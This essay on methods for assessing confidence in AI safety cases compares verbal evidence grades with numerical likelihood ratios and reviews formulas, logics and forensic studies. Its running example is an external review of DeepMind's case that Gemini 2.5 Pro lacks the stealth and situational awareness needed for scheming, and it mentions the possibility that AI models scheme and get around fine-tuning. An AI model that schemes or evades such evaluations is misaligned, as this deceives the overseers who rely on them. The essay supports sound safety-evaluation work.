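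"Ace of Hearts" is a conjunction of "ace" and "hearts", and the evidence bears only on the first part. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want evidence for every part of a conjunction before an assessor accepts it. For the same reason, they would reject the claim that Linda is a feminist bank teller. Alternatively, an assessor can work out the probabilities for the entailed claim and measure its confirmation. Safety cases also contain less obvious conjunctions. "The model lacks this ability with or without access to tools" is two claims, and tests run without tools directly address only one of them.

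DeepMind's argument instead requires only that the model lack either stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers graded the two abilities separately and published no grade for the combined claim, which can't be worked out from the two grades of "weak" alone. Suppose the absence of each ability starts at 50%, each suite has a ratio of 2, and the suites share no faults. If the abilities are unrelated, the probability that at least one is missing rises from 75% to 89%, a ratio of 2.7. If a model always has both or neither, it rises from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 4. The evidence supports the claim more strongly when the abilities go together, but the claim ends up less probable.

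### Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas

Because support doesn't pass reliably from one claim to another, methods for assessing a whole argument usually carry up how far people should believe each claim instead. Bloomfield and Rushby make this switch explicitly in their December 2025 report. Assessors first use a measure such as Good's to judge whether the evidence discriminates well enough between the claim and the counterclaim. Once they have accepted the evidence, they set the measure aside, estimate the posterior probability P(C|E), and carry that number up the argument. With a threshold ratio of 5, they would reject the evidence from the battery inspection, even though the battery is 92% likely to work. They would accept the evidence from the tank sensor but carry up a probability of only 50%.

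The inputs are these posteriors, together with a confidence for each sideclaim, which is a condition that has to hold for a step to be valid. For a step with a single subclaim,

confidence in parent = k × confidence in subclaim × confidence in sideclaim

where k allows for doubt about the inference itself. With 80% for the subclaim, 90% for the sideclaim and 0.95 for k, the parent gets 68.4%.

For steps with several subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidences or add up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Both rules give low values for any large argument, more or less regardless of what it says, so they no longer recommend them for general use. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims relate to one another. The table applies the formulas to subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

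| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (the most cautious rule) | 1 − sum of doubts | 55% |
| All needed, and independent | Product of confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
| Separate parts of equal importance | Average | 85% |
| Separate parts weighted 50:30:20 | Weighted average | 86.5% |
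| One covers everything the others do | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Diverse support for the same claim | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

The resulting probability for the top claim can depend more on the choice of formula than on the estimates. With the same three confidences, different formulas give probabilities from 55% to 99.7%.

Sometimes the right formula is clear. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a claim that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. This requires the developer to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline. The confidences in these steps are 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby show that multiplying is exactly right here, because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The example doesn't fit their own procedure well, though,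 because they assess confidence only in arguments whose claims people have already accepted as true, and it is hard to see how anyone could have accepted a claim with a confidence of 48%.

The formula for diverse support is the riskiest. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it gives 74% for two subclaims at 49% each, when the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap. A less obvious problem is that the formula combines posteriors, so it counts the prior twice. Suppose a load test raises the probability that a battery works from 90% to 99%, and a separate test, independent in the sense needed for adding weights, does the same. The formula multiplies the two doubts of 1% and leaves a doubt of 0.01%, while Bayes' theorem leaves 0.09%, about nine times as much. When the prior is unfavourable, the formula gives too low a probability. For a sensor that starts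 at 10% and reaches 50% on each of two such tests, it gives 75%, while Bayes' theorem gives 90%. The formula assumes that the doubts are independent, which differs from assuming that the evidence is independent given the claim and given the counterclaim.

The treatment of sideclaims can also make extra evidence look harmful. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but the assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are diverse enough, and multiplying by that figure lowers the result to 89.5%, less than testing gave alone. This is too severe, because the tests would still provide some confidence even if the methods were not diverse.

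Averages have a different weakness. Many strong subclaims can hide a weak one, as Graydon and Holloway showed in their critique of similar methods. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would already have rejected such an argument as unsound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values from their earlier method and would use them only for comparison. The same caution seems to apply to the new formulas.

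### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid numbers. Their method starts by giving each claim at the bottom of the argument one of three values: true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which means that it meets four criteria:

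- The evidence points clearly one way, there is enough of it, and people have looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- The source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified the evidence.
- The methods are recognised ones, correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

If the knowledge is not strong, assessors may still assume the claim, as long as somebody can enforce it or would notice if it stopped being true. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

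The values then go up the argument by the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", extended to three values. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for the justification of a step. The parent claim takes the value of the argument below it if the justification is true, and is uncertain if the justification is false or uncertain. This seems right, because a bad reason for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false.

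Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool does as well as an expert who inspects the structure close up. There is strong knowledge that the tool matches the experts when both work from the same images. But nobody in the example knows whether experts find more cracks in person than in photographs. The justification for moving from images to real inspections is therefore uncertain, and so is the top claim, however good the test results are.

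The method gives the top claim a single word, which will often be "uncertain". Hafver and colleagues say that any uncertain claim at the bottom makes the top claim uncertain too, though an "or" step should be an exception, since it needs only one true subclaim. They accept this strictness because they think people should refine an argument until no uncertainty remains, but the method discards most of what a grade expresses. DeepMind's stealth results are mixed and its critics dispute what the failures mean, so the claim about stealth in deployment would be "uncertain". It would probably be "uncertain" with moderate confirmation as well, so a developer who improved the evidence from weak to moderate would see no change in the top claim. The method is also untested on real cases.

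Hafver and colleagues mention a version of their rule with probabilities, where A is the argument and B its justification:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

If the justification fails, this method leaves confidence in the claim at 50%, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby's product leaves it at zero. For the program with 99.5% and 90%, this method gives 94.6% instead of the product's 89.5%. Hafver and colleagues advise against using it because the numbers would seem more precise than the knowledge justifies.

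### Certus

Diemert and Weber (2025) present *Certus*, a small programming language in which people state how confident they are in each piece of evidence and how confidence should pass from one claim to the next. They express confidence in terms such as "low", "med", "high" and "very high", with "zero" and "certain" at the ends of the scale. Each term stands for a fuzzy set, a range with gradual edges. In one illustration, "high" fully covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers those from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9.

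The user writes the rules for each step as a list of cases. One example is about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the assessors have at least high confidence that the system doesn't interact with the rest of the car in unknown ways, confidence in the parent claim depends only on how the system behaves within its known scope. If not, the parent takes the lower of the two values. Another rule caps the contribution of source code inspection at "high", however good the inspection was. Genetics uses the same kind of cap, and a reviewer could write one for failed tests that might share a fault.

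Users can also use ready-made rules. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes #MIN, which takes the lowest value among the subclaims, and #FUSE, which takes roughly their average. In the 2025 version, the averaging rule scores the terms from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the scores and rounds down. For example, "med" (3) and "very low" (1) average to 2, which is "low".

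Certus can therefore calculate with verbal grades, but its averaging works poorly for independent evidence. Two items at "high" average to "high", and so would twenty. Adding a favourable item at "low" to one at "high" lowers the result to "med", although even weak support should raise it a little. Averaging makes more sense for items that largely repeat one another. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) accumulates independent evidence and averages dependent evidence. A Certus user can write a rule that accumulates evidence, but has to recognise that the step needs one.

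Certus also has no separate setting for how much an item matters to its parent claim. Diemert and Weber leave this to the rules, which makes the reasoning visible but relies on each user to get it right. They called for studies of whether the method is usable and gives trustworthy results. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, has since evaluated it through a case study and analyses of properties such as stability, sensitivity and scalability. Those properties matter, but a method can have all of them and still assign high confidence to the top claim on the basis of poor judgements.

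Certus's terms describe confidence in a claim, not how strongly a piece of evidence supports it, so a reviewer can't enter "moderate confirmation" as "med". The sensor that survived the tank has much stronger support than the battery that merely looked undamaged. But confidence is 50% for the sensor and 92% for the battery, so in Certus a reviewer would enter the sensor around "med" and the battery well above it.

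## Verbal grades compared with point probabilities

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives three reasons for publishing grades instead of point estimates of how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Such estimates would be highly subjective. The items of evidence overlap, so they are not independent. And more exact arithmetic would not settle the main disputes, which are about whether the tests measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to deployment.

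### Testing the three reasons

A reviewer who grades evidence "weak" is still making a subjective judgement that the evidence is slightly more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and leaving out the number does not make that judgement more objective. A reviewer who publishes a ratio of 2.3 can expect to be asked why it isn't 2.6, and will have no good answer. A verbal grade avoids this problem, but "about 2" would mostly avoid it too. A number would also expose disagreements that the words hide, such as when two assessors both write "moderate" but one means 6 and the other 60.

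The overlap between tests is a good reason not to give each test its own number, because readers would be tempted to multiply the numbers. In the earlier example of tests with a shared fault, multiplying gave 27 when the true ratio was 3.33. Reviewers can still give one number for a whole suite. To grade the stealth suite, the reviewers had to allow for the overlap, and they could have made the same allowance in a ratio. Readers know that the team counted eleven situational awareness tasks as about three, but can't tell how much this lowered the grade.

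The dispute over validity and transfer is a better reason for using words. DeepMind and its critics could agree exactly on how often Gemini 2.5 Pro failed and still disagree about what the failures mean. A single ratio would hide that disagreement, while the reviewers' separate grades for proxy validity, performance and transfer show where the support weakens. But that benefit comes from splitting up the question and writing down reasons, which the reviewers could also have done with numbers.

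A number can even make this dispute easier to resolve. Much of it is about m, the chance that the tests would miss the ability if the model had it. Two people who put m at 10% and 50% know what they disagree about and can look for evidence, whereas if they had only written "moderate" and "weak", they would first have to find out why they differ.

### Counterexamples to calculated confidence

The best-known criticism of numbers concerns a more ambitious use of them, calculating confidence in a whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined 12 methods for this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where possible, then changed some of the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine methods. Two others had no worked example they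 could reproduce, and the last had an example unsuitable for the exercise.

In one of the examples, by Zhao and colleagues, a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. This assumes that the list of hazards is complete. The inventors put their confidence in the list at 85%, and Graydon and Holloway changed only that figure:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
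|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Someone who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would still be 86% confident in the system's safety. The three results lie on a straight line:

confidence in safety = 0.864 + 0.036 × confidence in the list

The list can therefore change the result by at most 3.6 percentage points. A reader who saw only the original answer, given to three decimal places, would have no reason to suspect this limit.

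Another counterexample involves a system with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one of them strongly unfavourable, the score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08.

Verbal inputs do not prevent such results. In one method, assessors use a verbal scale to answer four questions about a hazard log, including whether someone independent verified it and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who are known to be incompetent, but who worked independently and whose attendance at training is on record. All four answers can be "absolutely, with very high confidence", because records showing that the staff are incompetent still count as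 information on their competence. The method then rates the log as highly trustworthy.

These counterexamples are a strong argument against combining judgements mechanically, whether they are expressed in words or numbers. They have little bearing on the simpler task of stating a likelihood ratio for one body of evidence, which the study did not examine.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would already have rejected the version in the bottom row of the table as unsound. For the other two rows, they multiply the confidence in the list by 90%, the confidence that the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards. This gives 89.9% and 76.5%, so the result now depends on the confidence in the list.

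But for the bottom row, multiplying would give 0.09%, which is as hard to believe as 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, and an incomplete list of hazards doesn't make a system almost certain to be unsafe. The product is better understood as a lower limit on the probability that the claim is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about splitting and merging hazards is less convincing. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if ten subclaims at 95% replace the first, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because each tenth of a test campaign would inspire less confidence than the whole. That is true of test campaigns, where each part contains less evidence, but splitting a hazard narrows each claim without reducing the evidence. Anyone who is 95% sure that engineers have eliminated a hazard must be at least 95% sure that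 they have eliminated each form of it, so the average does rise. The solution is to give each of the ten parts a tenth of the original weight, which returns the average to 72.5%.

Even answering every counterexample would not show that the figures are trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system give similar results, and whether higher confidence goes with fewer accidents. The DeepMind reviewers report no such tests of their grades either.

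### What practitioners do

Few people who work on safety cases calculate their confidence in them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 relied on review, 12 looked for defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

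Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive one. The critics doubted that the methods work, that anyone can estimate the inputs reliably, and that a few numbers can express everything in a safety case. Some thought that a baseless number was worse than none, because people are used to trusting numbers in engineering. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove it. Ten of the 19 mentioned that it is difficult to interpret results, for example to decide whether 0.82 is enough to deploy a system or whether 0.87 would be.

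These opinions are weaker evidence than the numbers make them seem. Of the 13 critics, 11 knew of quantitative methods but had not used one on a real system, one learned about them during the interview, and one had unclear experience. Of the two people who had used such a method, one liked it and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviewers also recruited participants from their own professional networks.

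Practitioners have similar worries about qualitative methods. Nine of the 19 practitioners mentioned subjectivity, which Diemert and colleagues describe as a problem for both qualitative and quantitative assessment. Nine wondered how they could trust the result of any assessment. For those who searched for defeaters, one difficulty was knowing when to stop.

Thirteen also said that extra work was a barrier, but using words instead of probabilities may not save much of it. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* estimates that an argument with about 350 nodes would take 13 hours to assess with Certus, which accepts verbal inputs, and 14 hours with a Bayesian network, which needs probabilities. Judging the evidence accounts for 11 hours of each total. The estimates assume five minutes for each item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision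 about how to combine items. Five minutes per item seems optimistic, but a longer time would add the same amount to both totals.

### How consistently people grade in words

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, developed one of the methods that Graydon and Holloway examined, and tested it on people. Assessors use one verbal scale for their decision ("acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable") and another for their confidence in it, with six levels from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". An assessor might call a premise "with high confidence tolerable".

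The method converts these words into numbers. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, "high confidence" is 0.6 and "tolerable" is 2/3, so

belief = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4

disbelief = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2

uncertainty = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

Using separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty distinguishes a lack of evidence, which leaves uncertainty at 1, from strong evidence on both sides, which gives high belief and high disbelief. The reviewers' "mixed or neutral" grade covers both cases.

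Cyra and Górski did not know whether even spacing was right, so they ran an experiment to find better values. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, gave them a two-hour lecture and divided them into three groups, one for each kind of argument. Each student received five short arguments and judged the conclusion of each one ten times, with different assessments of the premises each time. The students then repeated ten of their 50 judgements as a check on consistency. The researchers excluded some participants, including one who cheated and some whose answers seemed plainly unreasonable, and analysed the remaining 24 questionnaires. They fitted separate values for each kind of argument, so the same phrase could stand for different numbers in different kinds of argument.

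Graydon and Holloway report that students' repeated judgements typically differed from their first ones by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the kind of argument. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 categories, so it agreed with the students nearly as well as they agreed with themselves. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but object that the researchers apparently fitted and tested the method on the same data, and that a few students may not set a good standard. Excluding unreasonable answers may also have made the students look more consistent than they are.

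The students judged whether to accept a conclusion, not how strongly evidence supports it. Still, an error of about one category would matter on a scale with only three grades of confirmation. If safety reviewers are no more consistent than the students, one who writes "weak" today might write "moderate" next month. The DeepMind grades for test performance and for deployment are only one step apart, so the written reasons are better evidence of a real difference than the grades.

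### What vague words cost

In 1961 a US-backed invasion of Cuba by exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had described its chances as "fair". Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who notes that people interpreted "fair chance" differently and that this contributed to the failure. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes an account by the writer Peter Wyden that a General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

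Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by using categories instead of numbers. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common verbal expressions, including ones recommended for intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

Suppose a forecaster gives some events a 60% chance and an equal number of others a 90% chance, and they happen exactly that often. A verbal scale calls both kinds "likely", which readers take to mean 75%. One measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is 0.24 for the 60% events and 0.09 for the 90% events. Replacing both forecasts with 75% adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to each average. This raises the overall average error by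 about 14%, from 0.165 to 0.1875.

Rounding does harm here because the forecaster could tell the two kinds of event apart. If the difference between 60% and 90% had been guesswork, rounding would have done no harm and might have helped. The tournament therefore shows that the forecasters' finer distinctions contained useful information. It doesn't show the same for safety reviewers, who rarely find out whether they were right, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Reviewers who grade evidence are also estimating a likelihood ratio, whereas the forecasters were estimating the probability of an event.

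Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of the opposite mistake. Engineers were seriously worried that the O-rings sealing joints in its booster rockets would fail in low temperatures. They expressed this concern in words, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns.

A vague word failed to convey a judgement about the Bay of Pigs invasion, and precise numbers drew attention away from a better-founded warning about Challenger. A different format might not have prevented either failure, but both cases suggest giving a number together with the reasoning behind it. Friedman and colleagues likewise recommend keeping verbal descriptions of uncertainty and adding numerical estimates to them.

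### Ranges and private estimates

A reviewer who can't defend a single number may be able to defend a range. If m is between 10% and 50%, the invented figures used earlier give a likelihood ratio between 1.9 and 6.8, which would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to between 66% and 87%. The width of the range shows how unsure the reviewer is, which a word such as "weak" does not. But the ends are still subjective, and an overconfident reviewer will make the range too narrow.

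For tests that a model failed, it may be enough to report the upper limit of 1/m. This requires only one estimate, and the developer can use it to see what to improve.

Limits can also deal with overlap between claims. Bloomfield and Rushby use Fréchet bounds, which hold however the claims depend on each other. If two claims have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is between 70% and 80%. But the range widens quickly as claims are added, and for seven claims at 90% each it runs from 30% to 90%.

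Reviewers can also test a verbal grade by making numerical estimates, which they don't have to publish. For example, to check the moderate grade for the claim that the model does worse than people on the stealth tasks, a reviewer might estimate that the model's weak performance had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 3. If the second estimate were 0.8, the ratio would be about 1.1, which is close to neutral.

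The one practitioner who favoured quantitative methods thought that experts give more useful assessments when they react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one. This may make estimation easier, but people tend to stay close to the first number they hear. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists this tendency, known as anchoring, among the biases likely to affect safety cases. Reviewers can reduce the risk by making their own estimates before they see anyone else's. If they keep those estimates private, outsiders see only the verbal grade, so the numbers improve the reviewers' judgement without making it easier to check.

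### A panel of language models

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also proposes getting the probabilities from language models. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The panel is 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. They estimate a probability in each round, stopping after five rounds or once the standard deviation of their answers falls below ten percentage points. The final figure is an average weighted towards panel members whose answers varied less between rounds.

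The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Although the site's human forecasters had more recent information, the panel was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. But good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which events would happen.

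The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a safety case on cyber misuse. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was between four and seven percentage points. The answers were fairly reproducible, but they barely distinguished between the seven defeaters. Reproducibility is also weak evidence of accuracy because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reports medium confidence is repeatable too.

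Fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their opinions aren't independent. Giving more weight to panel members who rarely change their answers may reward stubbornness as much as knowledge. The lowest estimate, 19%, was for the defeater that AI models scheme and get around their fine-tuning. This estimate might be correct, but a language model is an odd choice as the only judge of whether AI models scheme. A newer model would probably forecast better than GPT-4o-mini, but its copies would still share their errors.

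The panel may be more useful for finding questions that need human attention. On the Metaculus questions, it tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed more, although this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The researchers suggest combining language models with human experts.

### Which form suits which purpose

Verbal grades are easiest to defend when reporting on one disputed body of evidence, as in the DeepMind review. Nobody had data on how often such tests miss an ability, and the reviewers' reasons mattered more than the exact strength of support. But this argument depends on the lack of good numbers, since none of these studies shows that reviewers judge evidence more accurately with verbal grades than with probabilities.

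The evidence against numbers is strongest when people use a calculated confidence to decide whether to deploy a system. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples apply directly to that use, and a figure can be reproducible without being a sound basis for the decision. Numbers have the most support for forecasts that people can later score, which include some parts of a safety case, such as a prediction that a company will detect new cyberattacks within a day.

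Even rough numbers also help assessors work out what a set of judgements implies. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers a small part of an argument with seven components that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the result, assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. If "high confidence" means 90% and the components are independent, confidence that all seven hold is only 48%, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from seven grades of "high".

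Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for a similar problem, the risk that remains because the safety argument itself may be wrong:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose an argument concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a million per year. Assessors are 99% sure that the argument is right, and think the chance would be one in a thousand if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the assessors don't know whether that chance is 1% or 3%, a rough calculation shows that they should try to reduce it before refining the one-in-a-million estimate.

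## How a grade is mistaken for a probability, and how to report it

Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI model needs to know how probable it is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A grade describes only how strongly particular evidence supports that claim. A reader who has only the grade may mistake it for the probability, and read "the tests provide moderate confirmation that the model lacks the ability" as "it is moderately probable that the model lacks the ability".

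A reader mistakes a grade for a probability in two steps. First, the reader leaves out the tests and thinks "it is moderately confirmed that the model lacks the ability", so "moderately" describes the claim instead of the evidence. Then the reader takes "confirmed" in its ordinary sense. A confirmed booking is a definite one, so something moderately confirmed sounds fairly probable.

A reader who mistakes a grade for a probability in effect treats the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds and leaves out the prior odds. The likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds only if the claim's probability was 50% before the evidence was considered.

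Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a shoeprint at a crime scene matches the suspect's shoes, and one person in 100 owns such shoes. A prosecutor who says there is only a 1% chance that someone else left the print commits this fallacy. If 10,000 people could have committed the crime, about 100 others would match, so based on the print alone, the probability that the suspect left it is about 1%.

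### The size of the error

The table shows how evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 or 0.1 should change the probability of claims with different prior probabilities.

| Probability before the evidence | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 90% | 99% | 47% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91% |

A reader who takes a ratio of 10 for the odds on the claim will believe it at 91% in every row. If r is the likelihood ratio, the odds this reader assumes, divided by the correct odds, are

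r / (r × prior odds) = 1 / prior odds

The size of the error, measured in odds, depends only on the prior, not on the strength of the evidence. The reader overstates the odds by a factor of 99 if the claim started at 1%, and understates them by a factor of 9 if it started at 90%. The error becomes harmless only when the evidence is so strong that the claim is nearly certain either way, as with a ratio of a million.

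The last column shows that a disconfirmed claim can still be probable. Evidence with a ratio of 0.1 leaves a 99% claim at 91%, so "disconfirmation" does not mean that the claim is false. But 91% may not be high enough. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the chance that it has the ability has risen from 1% to 9%, which could be a good reason to stop a deployment.

### Too safe or too dangerous

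The misreading can bias a decision in either direction. Suppose a company tests a new model whose predecessor almost had a dangerous ability, and assessors start out thinking there is only a 10% chance that the new model lacks it. The model fails the tests, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the reviewers write "strong confirmation". The probability that the model lacks the ability is now 53%. An executive who takes the grade to mean 91% will think there is a 9% chance that the model has the ability, when the chance is 47%.

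Now suppose the model is small, and the prior probability that it lacks the ability is 99%. The company runs a few cheap tests with a combined likelihood ratio of 2, and the reviewers write "weak confirmation". That probability is now about 99.5%, but a reader who takes the grade to mean odds of 2 to 1 will think there is a one-in-three chance that the model is dangerous. The company might then hold back a harmless product, or spend money on safeguards that another model needs more.

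Readers who compare DeepMind's paper with its review could mistake a grade for a probability and see a contradiction. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that the abstract of DeepMind's paper uses the phrase "almost certainly incapable", which describes a probability. The reviewers found only "weak confirmation" that the model lacks top human-level stealth in deployment. Both could be right. If "almost certainly" means at least 95%, and the stealth tests have a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who started at about 90% could end up almost certain that the model lacks such stealth. DeepMind would then need good reasons for the 90% that don't come from the same tests.

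### Experiments with jurors, judges and lawyers

Most of the experiments on this problem come from forensic science, where experts have to explain the strength of evidence to people with no training in statistics. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers on the subject. The participants were jurors, students, lawyers and members of the public, so applying the results to people who read safety cases takes some judgement.

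Many of the studies measured what the review calls an effective likelihood ratio. Researchers asked participants how probable they thought a claim was, presented the evidence, and asked again. They then converted both answers to odds and divided the second by the first to find how much weight each person gave the evidence. For example, someone who goes from 20% to 40% has used a ratio of about 2.7.

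People usually gave evidence far too little weight. When an expert presented a ratio of one million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten. Some of this may come from the way researchers asked the question, because a person who answers in whole percentages from 1 to 99 can't show an effective ratio above 9,801. Some of the underweighting may also be sensible. A juror who thinks there is a 1% chance that the laboratory mixed up its samples shouldn't give a match an effective ratio much above 100, however rare the DNA profile. A median below ten would require much more distrust.

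Estimates of how common the prosecutor's fallacy is depend heavily on how researchers test for it. One method is to ask people for their own estimates and count those who repeat the likelihood ratio as their odds. In a 2002 study by Nance and Morris, 8% of people who had heard a ratio of 25 did this. In a 2025 study by Thompson and colleagues, participants watched a video of an expert presenting a ratio of 30 or 3,000, and 17% of those who received no explanation of the ratio committed the fallacy. The 17% excludes people whose initial estimate was 50%, for whom repeating the ratio is correct.

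The other way is to show people a fallacious statement and ask whether it is correct. In 2015, Thompson and Newman did this with 541 people recruited online, who read about a DNA or shoeprint comparison and then judged two versions of the fallacy, one of which was "it is 100 times more likely that the DNA came from the defendant". Bali and colleagues used one such statement in 2021. Both teams compared three ways of presenting the evidence: a likelihood ratio, the probability that a random person would match, and a verbal grade of support.

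| Accepted a fallacious statement | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a random match | Verbal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Newman (at least one of two) | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Bali and colleagues | 93% | 74% | 84% |

These rates are far above 8% or 17%. Morrison and colleagues suspect many participants agreed with the statements because the wording resembled what they had just read. That would explain the low 26%, since neither of Thompson and Newman's statements looked like a verbal grade. The review therefore suggests the fallacy may be less common than people fear.

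The low rates are only partly reassuring for verbal grades, because they count only people whose odds exactly match a number they heard. Someone who reads "strong support" and concludes "very probable" has copied no number, so the method misses them. Verbal grades may look safer than numbers partly because the error is harder to detect.

Professional experience helps people interpret forensic evidence, but not enough to prevent mistakes. In 1998, Taroni and Aitken showed people excerpts from real court transcripts. Criminal-justice professionals accepted the fallacious ones 15% of the time, compared with 69% for students of forensic medicine. In a Dutch study, criminal judges and defence lawyers who were given fictitious forensic reports understood likelihood ratios poorly, mainly because of the prosecutor's fallacy, yet rated their own understanding highly. Forensic professionals did much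 better but still made many mistakes. Readers' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a grade.

*The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students* (van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues) compared how 269 professionals and 96 students interpreted fingerprint reports. Participants were asked, among other things, whether there was more than a 50% chance that the fingermark belonged to the suspect. Across this study and an earlier one by the same team, 40% to 42% of those who had read a likelihood ratio of five million said yes, as did 31% of those who had read "extremely strong". The team counted "yes" as the prosecutor's fallacy, because the report gave no probability that the mark was the suspect's. Morrison and colleagues reply that participants could reasonably have combined the report with their own prior. They are clearly right about the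 ratio of five million, because anyone with a prior above one in five million should have said yes.

### Weak support taken as opposition

People can also mistake weak support for evidence against a claim, which may matter more for safety reviews. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. Some participants read a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of guilt, and others read the verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" support. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, the number made the defendant seem slightly more guilty, as it should, but the words made the defendant seem less guilty than before. Martire's team called this drop the weak evidence effect.

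In a second study, published in 2014, Martire's team found the effect in 64% of participants who read only the words and 13% of those who read a number. The effect did not always appear. When "weak or limited" evidence favoured the defence in one of the 2013 experiments, the typical participant did not take it as evidence of guilt.

Two of the four main findings of the DeepMind review are graded "weak confirmation", and both concern the claims that matter for deployment. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, sees the words "weak confirmation" and drops to 60%. The reader's odds have fallen from 4 to 1.5, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, so the reader has treated evidence that the reviewers counted in favour of the claim as evidence against it.

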